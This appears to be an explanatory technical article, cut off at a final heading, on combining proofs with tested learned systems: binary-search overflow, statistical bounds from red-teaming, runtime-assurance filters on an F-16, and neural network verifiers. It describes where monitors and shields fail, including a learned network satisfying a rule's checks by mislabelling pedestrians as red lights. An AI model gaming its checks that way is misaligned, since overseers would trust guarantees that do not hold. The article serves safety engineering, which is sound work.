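# Combining formally verified components with learned systems that are defended by testing

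## What it means to combine proof and testing in one system

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, to show that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. It works much less well on learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives two reasons: verification tools scale poorly, and many of the properties people care about have no analytical form for a tool to check. Developers therefore mostly test learned components and harden them against the failures they find.

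In a hybrid system, some part or single property has a proof, and the rest has only been tested. Examples include an F-16 with a proved safety filter and a coding agent whose actions pass through a verified monitor. The proof's value depends on exactly what it covers, and it is easy to be mistaken about that coverage even for one line of code.

### A small proof, and a bug it missed

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, and computes the midpoint as (*low* + *high*)/2, rounded down. An obvious requirement is that the midpoint never falls outside the range:

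$$low \le mid \le high$$

Since *low* is at most *high*, the sum *low* + *high* lies between 2·*low* and 2·*high*, so half the sum lies between *low* and *high*. Rounding down cannot push it below *low*, because *low* is a whole number. This proof covers every such pair of whole numbers, and there are infinitely many of them.

Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search that he proved correct and then tested. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that it still had a bug, as did the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library. Both found the middle of the range being searched by halving *low* + *high*, the sum of the positions at its two ends. Computers commonly store an integer in 32 bits, and the largest value that fits is $2^{31}-1$, about 2.1 billion. In a list of more than about a billion elements, the sum can exceed that limit. If *low* and *high* are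 both $2^{30}$, the sum wraps round to $-2^{31}$, and the program computes the middle position as $-2^{30}$. The bug went unnoticed for some twenty years, presumably because few people had lists that long.

The proof above is correct for whole numbers of any size, but the program uses 32-bit integers. Computing the midpoint as *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 removes the overflow, and a proof about 32-bit arithmetic then covers all of the roughly $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of non-negative positions. Testing them at a billion pairs a second would take about 73 years. Software can also find the original fault without anyone guessing it first. The documentation of SBV, a library that passes questions about programs to an automated solver, includes this midpoint line, and the tool reports an addition overflow.

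### What a guarantee consists of

The midpoint example has all the parts of a formal guarantee. The *specification* is the precise requirement to be proved, here that the midpoint stays in range. The *input set* is the set of inputs that the proof covers, here pairs of positions. An *assumption* is a condition on sensors, environment, software or translation without which the proof does not apply; Bentley's was that integers never overflow. The *trusted base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A *verified component* is a part of a system with a proof that it meets its specification under stated assumptions.

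Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. This specification is precise but rather weak, because a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

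*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checkers, treats specifications as the remaining risk because nobody can prove that a specification is adequate. Reviewers in that project found real defects, some of them in the published standards from which the specifications came. Testing can help expose gaps in a specification. If someone deliberately breaks the code and the broken version still passes the proof but fails ordinary tests, the specification is missing a requirement that the tests check.

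Assumptions are easier to list, at least for conventional software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs, list theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. They report that the proof reaches down to the C code and, on some processors, to the machine code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler on those processors. The proof still assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works to specification, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory directly. Some assumptions about the physical world always remain and have to be validated by other means, and the developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions.

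The trusted base also includes the proof checker and whatever translates the author's text for it. The Ethereum Foundation points out that a fault in Lean's translation step could lead the checker to approve a valid proof of the wrong statement, though it could not make a false statement provable.

Testing a verified system can find bugs in the parts its proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which an AI agent fuzzed lean-zip, running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which is in the trusted base of every Lean program, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads zip archives, which had no theorems written about it. A 156-byte file was enough to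 trigger either bug.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with formal proofs. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. Kobeissi went looking for failures, so the count doesn't measure how often verified code fails. The four cases are still a reason to keep checking components even after they have been formally verified.

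### What tests can show

An *empirical defence* is a protection whose strength is known only from tests. Examples include adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, and trained filters that block harmful requests. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, finds failures to fix and provides much of the evidence that the fixes work.

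Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester runs $n$ independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The tester then asks how large $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising, say less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent tests find no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting zero complications in series of more than 30 patients. An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and an upper bound of 1 in a million takes about three million.

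The same arithmetic works at other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to learned controllers, which choose a system's actions, and finds that about 45 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. For language models, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response support a harm rate below 1% at the usual 95% confidence. Existing benchmarks can easily supply that many prompts.

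Testing gives much weaker evidence about rare harms. One example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, used to distinguish a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. Kaur finds that a clean result, with no harm observed, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which would lower a 50% probability to about 43%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve those odds once the harm rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000.

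All of this requires the tests to be independent and to resemble the inputs the system will meet in use. The tester must also fix $n$ beforehand or use a method that allows for stopping early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives such a method. It updates an upper bound on the chance of a failure not yet seen as testing proceeds. With high probability the bound stays valid at every step, so testers can stop as soon as it falls below their threshold. This method also requires the inputs to be drawn independently from one distribution.

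An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, ordinary users will hardly ever notice, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time and see a failure rate of 100%. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on both the model and the procedure people use to elicit harm.

Skilled red-teaming can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But those percentages are illustrative, and real ones would have to be measured for each attack method. They also describe only the methods the red team has. *Science of Safe AI* notes that systems that do well on known attacks can often fail on new ones.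 A proof over an input set has no such gap within that set, because it covers every input in the set, including those an attacker would pick.

### Two designs

Engineers can bring a proof into a learned system in two quite different ways.

One way to combine them is to put a verified module inside or around the learned part. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Rewards and penalties in training encourage a model to follow a rule, but it may still break the rule on some future input. A separate layer can enforce the rule by checking each proposed action and rejecting or repairing any that would break it. *Runtime assurance* means watching a running system and changing its action when it would otherwise break a safety condition. A *shield* is a component that does this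 by replacing a learned controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. This approach is attractive because the module can be small and nobody has to prove anything about the network.

The weakness is that the verified module often depends on the network for its information about the world. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because the correct action is the same for both, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and every check on the rule still passes. If the same network is then used in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the rule permits the vehicle to drive at pedestrians.

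The other design is to prove a property of the trained model itself. A common one is *local robustness*, which means that changing a given input by less than a stated amount does not alter the model's output. Another requires every input in a given range to produce an output in a permitted range, as in the ACAS Xu benchmark, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions. The model's *certified region* is the set of inputs on which it has been shown to meet its specification. The guarantee applies directly to the learned part, so there is no separate module to trust at run time. These proofs are usually limited to narrow properties or small networks, and *Science of Safe AI* reports that strong bounds of this kind are hard to obtain for large language models.

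*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges such methods along a spectrum. Networks trained without requirements are at one end, and networks whose architecture makes it impossible to violate the requirements are at the other. Shield layers and verification after training fall in between.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A proof about one part of a system is of little use until it is connected to the other parts. The standard technique for this is *assume-guarantee reasoning*. An engineer proves each part correct under stated assumptions about the other parts, then checks that the other parts' guarantees satisfy those assumptions.

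*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine that steers by camera is usually split into an observer, which estimates the machine's position from images, and a controller, which acts on that estimate. One might prove that the controller keeps a car in its lane as long as the estimate is never off by more than 20 centimetres. If one could also prove that the observer is that accurate, the two proofs together would show that the whole system keeps the car in its lane.

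For a neural network looking at real streets, that second proof is normally impossible, because nobody has a formula for what the streets will look like. Systems without neural networks can have the same difficulty. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain that engineers cannot prove that assumptions about an environment hold before they know which environment the system will run in, and propose monitoring the assumptions while the system runs.

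Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a real system has a property if the proof holds for the model of the system and the assumptions hold for the real system in its real surroundings. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled machines. About 54% of the labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even for systems that contained such networks. This is a problem for hybrid systems because the assumption most likely to fail is often the one about the learned part.

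### The inequality

A short piece of probability puts proof and testing on the same scale. Let $V$ be the event that the system violates its specification and $A$ the event that the assumptions hold. Every violation happens either while the assumptions hold or while they do not, so

$$P(V) = P(V \text{ and not } A) + P(V \text{ and } A)$$

A violation together with a failed assumption cannot be more likely than the failed assumption alone. Therefore

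$$P(V) \le P(\text{not } A) + P(V \text{ and } A)$$

The chance of a violation is at most the chance that an assumption fails plus the chance of a violation while the assumptions hold. A proof makes the second term zero, but someone still has to estimate the first by testing. For a proved property of a model, the assumptions $A$ include the condition that the input lies in the certified region.

Take a warehouse cart with a learned controller and a verified braking module. Suppose engineers have proved that the cart never hits a person, provided that the distance sensor never overstates a gap by more than 10 centimetres and the brakes deliver their rated force. They check the sensor on 3,000 independent trips and the brakes on 30,000, and find no failure. The $3/n$ rule gives at most 1 in 1,000 for the sensor and 1 in 10,000 for the brakes. The chance that at least one of them fails is no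 more than the sum, so

$$P(V) \le 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0 = 0.0011 \text{ per trip}$$

Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. For a cart that makes 10,000 trips a year, the bound allows an average of 11 collisions a year.

That is not an impressive number. Engineers with no proof at all could have run the whole cart on 3,000 trips, seen no collision, and reported a bound of 1 in 1,000. So what did the proof buy? Mainly a change in what needs testing. The engineers can check a distance sensor against a tape measure, with nobody standing in front of the cart. The zero also holds for anything the learned controller does, including what it does after retraining or under an attacker's influence. (It is not quite as clean as that. A new controller may take the cart into dark corners where the sensor works less well, and then the sensor needs testing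 again.)

The bound is also loose, since most sensor errors happen when nobody is nearby. Tightening it requires separate evidence about how often a failed assumption leads to harm. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) addresses the reverse problem by bounding the chance that a system stays safe although its assumptions have failed. The bound is the sum of an error term for the model and one for the assumption. If the sum is small, an alarm about a broken assumption deserves attention.

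An attacker changes only one part of the calculation, the figure of 1 in 1,000. It no longer applies when someone can make the assumption fail at will, for example by hanging a mirror in the aisle to fool the sensor. $V$ covers only violations of the written specification, so a cart that parks across a fire exit does not count, because it has not hit anyone.

Sometimes the proof is itself probabilistic, and the last term is small but not zero. Watson et al. (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, bound the chance of error for models of a taxiing aircraft and a small racing car. Peper and colleagues estimate both terms. They build a model of the system from data, with ranges instead of exact probabilities, and prove that the chance of a violation within the model is at most β. Then they collect data in a new environment and calculate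 the probability, at most γ, that this environment falls outside the model. Adding the two gives a bound of γ + β. They tried the method on a synthetic task and on a simulated car that must climb a hill, both far simpler than driving on a street, and it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones.

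## A proved safety filter on an F-16

The *Simplex* architecture, which dates from the 1990s, contains an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, by pairing it with a backup. The primary controller does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it. The backup is simple enough to trust and does little more than keep the machine safe. A monitor watches the machine's state, and a switch gives control to the backup when a safety condition is about to fail. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the primary controller can be anything, including a human pilot.

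The hard part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine within the smaller set of states from which the backup can still recover. Engineers can work out that set in advance, or the monitor can keep simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switch just before the simulated recovery would fail.

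The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) simulates the jet's recovery path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times normal gravity. The F-16 fleet received it in autumn 2014. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

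The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes more sense given that pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not object to a recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system stays off during landing and refuelling, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

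### NASA's proof of the switch

A monitor that can take over an aircraft needs checking too. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote a general proof of the Simplex switch in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They model the system as a loop. While a monitoring condition *M* holds, the primary controller runs, and the monitor checks *M* again at least every τ seconds. When *M* fails, the backup runs. To prove that a particular system is safe, an engineer picks a handover condition *G* and proves three things:

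1. At the start, the system is safe and either *M* or *G* holds.
2. From a safe state, the primary controller cannot make the system unsafe between checks, and if *M* has failed then *G* holds.
3. From any state in which *G* holds, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The primary controller can be a neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works internally. But nobody could prove the second item about a controller that might do anything at all, so Slagel and colleagues assume limits on the aircraft's speed.

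One of their three drone examples shows what the speed limit is for. An untrusted controller flies the drone freely inside a circle. In a warning ring around the circle, the backup turns the drone and flies it back to the centre. The ring has to be as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks, plus twice its turning radius. A drone that flies at up to 28 m/s and is checked every half second can cover 14 m between checks. If it turns at half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second, its turning radius at that speed is 56 m, so the ring must be 126 m wide. A tailwind that pushed the drone to 35 m/s would break the 28 m/s assumption.

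In another example, one drone follows another, and the backup brakes to keep them apart. While working on this proof, Slagel and colleagues found that the time between checks must not exceed the range of possible speeds divided by the braking rate, which is useful to know before building the drone. The example also shows why the machine-checked files matter more than the article about them. Suppose both drones fly at 5 to 15 m/s, the follower brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. In the worst case, the follower gets 5 m closer before the next check and another 10 m closer while braking, so the backup needs 15 m to spare. The formula printed in the paper gives about 9.4 m. Either it is a misprint or the model in PVS somehow excludes this worst case. NASA has published the PVS files, so anyone can check.

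Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry. Their motion models are also very simple; for example, the two drones in the braking example move along a line.

### Control barrier functions

Switching between controllers can be abrupt, and switching back and forth near the limit can wear out actuators and give passengers an unpleasant ride. *Control barrier functions* are a gentler method that changes the requested command only as much as safety requires.

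The method starts with a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For an aircraft that must stay above a certain altitude, *h* can be its height above that floor. The filter then limits how fast *h* may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

Here *a* is a positive constant that the designer picks. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. When *h* reaches zero, the right-hand side is zero as well, so *h* may not fall at all. If the machine always used the full allowance, *h* would shrink as

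$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-at}$$

which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Any command that meets the condition keeps *h* at or above this curve, so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

The last step is to choose a command. At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u = \arg\min_{v} \|v - u_{\text{requested}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x, v) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

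In words, it finds the command closest to the requested one that meets the condition. If the requested command already meets it, nothing changes.

Suppose a pilot could command vertical speed directly, and let *a* be 0.5 per second. The filter then limits the descent speed, in metres per second, to half the aircraft's height above the floor in metres. At 100 m the aircraft may descend at up to 50 m/s, and at 20 m at up to 10 m/s. If the pilot holds a 30 m/s descent from 100 m, the filter does not intervene until 60 m, where the limit is 30 m/s. It then slows the descent, and ten seconds later the aircraft is still about 40 cm above the floor. The pilot can climb freely at any time. A larger *a* would let the aircraft approach faster and brake later.

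### Why a real aircraft needs more

The filter on the F-16 commands a load factor, the number of g that the wings should pull. The load factor bends the flight path, which changes the vertical speed only over time. At any given instant, dh/dt does not depend on the filter's command, so the optimisation above cannot change it.

The aircraft can also accelerate upwards only so fast. Suppose it is 20 m above its floor and descending at 50 m/s, which satisfies *h* ≥ 0. If the load factor may not exceed 4 g, and 1 g of that counteracts gravity, the aircraft can accelerate upwards at no more than about 29 m/s². It needs about 42 m to stop descending, so it will go through the floor. A good *h* has to be negative for states like this one. Engineers can write such a function for a car approaching a wall, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical for vehicles with many state variables.

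Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get round this by returning to the Simplex idea of a backup manoeuvre. Their filter, called Guardrails, has one: a level turn through 180 degrees. It keeps simulating this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way:

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h(x_t) \right\}$$

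Here $x_t$ is the predicted state after *t* seconds of the turn, *T* is how far ahead the filter looks, and $h_b$ is non-negative once the aircraft has completed the turn. If $h_I$ is zero or more, the backup turn can still keep the aircraft safe. The backup controller respects the limits on roll rate and load factor, so the simulation never relies on a turn that exceeds them.

Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

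$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to take over. λ is almost zero far from every limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second while the backup rolls away at 20. With λ at 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area at 10 degrees per second, but with λ at 0.9, it rolls away at 14.

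The blended command is generally not the safe command closest to the pilot's. Finding that one would require the derivative of $h_I$, which means calculating how the whole simulated turn changes with each of the model's eight state variables. Blending avoids this calculation, and a theorem still guarantees that $h_I$ stays at zero or above in the model if it starts there. Its proof is ordinary mathematics about the control method, and Singletary and colleagues do not report a machine-checked proof of the flight software. A computer can also check only a finite number of points along the simulated turn. Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove safety between the points, though smaller steps or slightly tighter limits can address this.

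### The flight tests

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing new control software. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, no one had flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. The five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California covered fourteen test scenarios, in which the pilot's job was to try to break the limits.

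In the first test described, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more than 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than that limit, but the load measured on board exceeded it by fractions of a g.

The altitude test set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot always kept some control because λ never reached 1. While the pilot pushed against the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down for nearly a minute as control passed back and forth. Guardrails began to intervene fairly far above the floor.

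To test the geofence, a boundary around forbidden airspace, the pilot flew straight at it. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside the fence. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll into the forbidden area, and λ stayed close to 1. The remaining tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended toward the fence, turned away, then tried again while also reaching the altitude floor. The pilot pulled up hard, and Guardrails allowed the climb but held the commanded load to 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly challenged all the limits over ten minutes. The jet never crossed the fence or the floor, although the measured load again went slightly over its limit.

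Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is true only if the g overshoots don't count as failures. Even if all fourteen tests had been perfect, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 19% per test. The flights are more useful as a check on whether the aircraft resembles the model closely enough for the theorem to have practical value.

### The model, the sensors and the actuators

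In the model, the F-16 is a point moving through still air with its nose pointing exactly along its path. Its roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a *first-order lag*, meaning each closes the gap to its command at a rate proportional to the gap.

The g overshoots come from that last assumption. A quantity with a first-order lag approaches its target without passing it, so in the model, capping the command at 4 g also caps the load at 4 g, and the proof takes one line. The real actuators are more complicated and do overshoot. As with the midpoint bug, the proof is correct but applies to something slightly different from what was built. Singletary and colleagues say they chose the cap to keep the design simple. They could remove the violations by setting the commanded limit a little lower, or by using a better actuator model and treating the load as part of the aircraft's state.

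Errors in speed and wind could matter more near a geofence. The radius of a level turn is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where *V* is the speed and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank it is about 2.4 km, and an aircraft flying 10% faster than the filter believes needs about 21% more room. At 200 m/s, turning from head-on to parallel takes about 18 seconds, during which a 20 m/s wind could carry the jet some 370 m towards the fence. Guardrails keeps recalculating from the latest state, so it can respond to drift as it happens. That helps in practice, but the theorem does not cover it.

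Singletary and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the model. They reply that aerospace engineers routinely design controllers with simplified models, and that other researchers have proved results connecting safety in a simple model to safety in the full system. Engineers have used such methods on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. This is a reasonable argument for trying the filter on a jet, but they say only that these results may be applied to the aircraft. They do not calculate how large the model's errors are on VISTA or how much margin would cover them.

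Singletary and colleagues also acknowledge the bobbing and the early interventions. A blend that gave the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control, and they gave the pilot priority. In some tests, the jet lost speed rapidly. The specification did not cover this, and Guardrails had no limit to prevent it. The researchers suggest adding limits on the nose's angle to the horizon and to the airflow.

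The filter also needs data on the aircraft's position and motion. VISTA's own systems supplied this data, and the reported tests did not include deliberately faulty data. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested a filter with measured data on a smaller scale. They flew small drones that imitated a spacecraft inspecting another one, with a barrier-function filter meant to keep the two at least 10 m apart at the scale of the imitated orbit. A conventional controller was set to steer toward a collision. The simulated spacecraft kept its distance when the filter used simulated positions, but it went inside the limit when the filter used camera measurements of the real drone. This broke the requirement the filter was meant to enforce, although the spacecraft settled near the boundary and did not go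 on to a collision, which is a useful feature of this kind of filter.

Dunlap and colleagues suggest *robust* control barrier functions, which build in an allowance for disturbances. In the altitude example, suppose a downdraught could add up to 5 m/s to the descent. The filter would then permit a commanded descent of 5 m/s at 20 m, instead of 10. At 10 m it would permit none, and below that it would command a climb. The pilot loses some usable airspace, and someone still has to show that downdraughts never exceed 5 m/s.

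### A human at the controls

A human pilot gave the commands in all the VISTA tests. No one has shown that Guardrails can contain a learned controller on a fighter jet.

This hardly matters for the theorem, which applies to any primary controller whose commands do not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. Most neural networks meet that condition. But the physical tests did not cover everything a neural network might do. It could reverse its commands many times a second, faster than any pilot can move a stick, and so cause actuator behaviour that the first-order lag leaves out. It might also spend hours flying along the limits because it scored well there in training. The pilots did attack the limits on purpose, but only a small number of times. The pilot also added a layer of safety, and ended one of the combined tests by taking over from Guardrails.

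The drone experiments do include learned controllers, and engineers use similar filters as shields for learned robot controllers. In simulation, Dunlap and colleagues' filter kept one neural network within its speed limits but left some inspection points unseen. When the same network used measured positions, the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall. The spacecraft filter had no rule about walls, so a separate filter had to intervene to protect the drone.

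AI agents now fly F-16s fairly often. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that one was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human pilot on board to monitor it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out 27 interceptions in eight flights on VISTA. The missing test may also have taken place. An Air Force release, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026), describes an April programme that put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the jet and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within set limits. The release gives no results and does not say whether the rules were Guardrails.

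## Proving properties of a whole neural network and of the device it controls

Some engineers prove a property of the neural network itself, whereas the F-16 filter needed no proof about the controller behind it. If the network steers a car or runs a drug pump, engineers can then use that property as one step in a proof about the whole machine.

### How a verifier bounds the output

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in some set produces an acceptable output. It can't try every input, so it calculates with ranges of values. Verifiers work best on networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

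Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs both lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

The specification is that *y* never exceeds 0.

The crudest method, *interval bound propagation*, passes the ranges through one operation at a time. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The output is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method doesn't track that both terms depend on the same inputs. The first term reaches 1 only when $x_1$ is 1, and then the second term is at least 1.

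*Linear bound propagation* keeps the formulas instead of just the ranges. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Putting that line in place of the first ReLU gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} - (x_1 + x_2) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{3x_2}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

That is twice as good, and if the specification had been *y* ≤ 0.6 the verifier could stop here.

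To get down to 0, the verifier splits the problem at the point where the first ReLU changes its behaviour. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, this ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and

$$y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = -2x_2 \le 0$$

If $x_1 < x_2$, it outputs zero, and

$$y = -(x_1 + x_2) \le 0$$

Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 0. (The splitting only helps because the verifier keeps the formulas. With plain intervals, the case $x_1 \ge x_2$ would still give a bound of 1.)

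The leading verifiers automate these steps in a procedure called *branch and bound*. They search for a counterexample, compute a linear bound, and split wherever the bound is too loose, repeating until they have an answer or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases. A network in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance family has 300 neurons, so there are $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of neurons being on or off. Verifiers never check most of these individually, because many neurons are always on or always off within a small set of inputs, and a single linear bound often settles a whole group of cases.

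No known method verifies every network quickly. The problem is NP-complete, a result that *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) attributes to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the network's size would lead to such methods for thousands of other problems that have none yet. NP-completeness doesn't show how slow the best method has to be, and it concerns the hardest networks, which may be nothing like the ones engineers want to verify. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well verifiers work in practice.

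### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that attempted up to 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The limits are short, ranging from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier, and an hour for a few problems from the aerospace industry.

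The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It correctly answered 3,409 problems, or 94%, giving proofs for 2,073 and counterexamples for 1,336.

The same tool won in 2025, solving 3,181 of 3,448 problems (92%), according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the organisers added and dropped benchmarks. Results on benchmarks used in both years allow a better comparison, although some of the problems changed.

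| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner, 2025 | Solved by the winner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 95.6% | 80% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% | 80% |
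| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 100% |

Progress is clearer over a longer period. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, taking less than two minutes per problem.

These percentages don't estimate how much of the world's AI is verifiable, because the people who propose benchmarks pick networks that the tools can read and often remove the easiest problems. Many of the networks were also specially trained to be easier to verify, which lowers their accuracy. In one set of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel classified 84% of test images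 correctly. For 66%, a verifier could also prove that no change of that size would alter the correct answer. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

### When verifiers disagree

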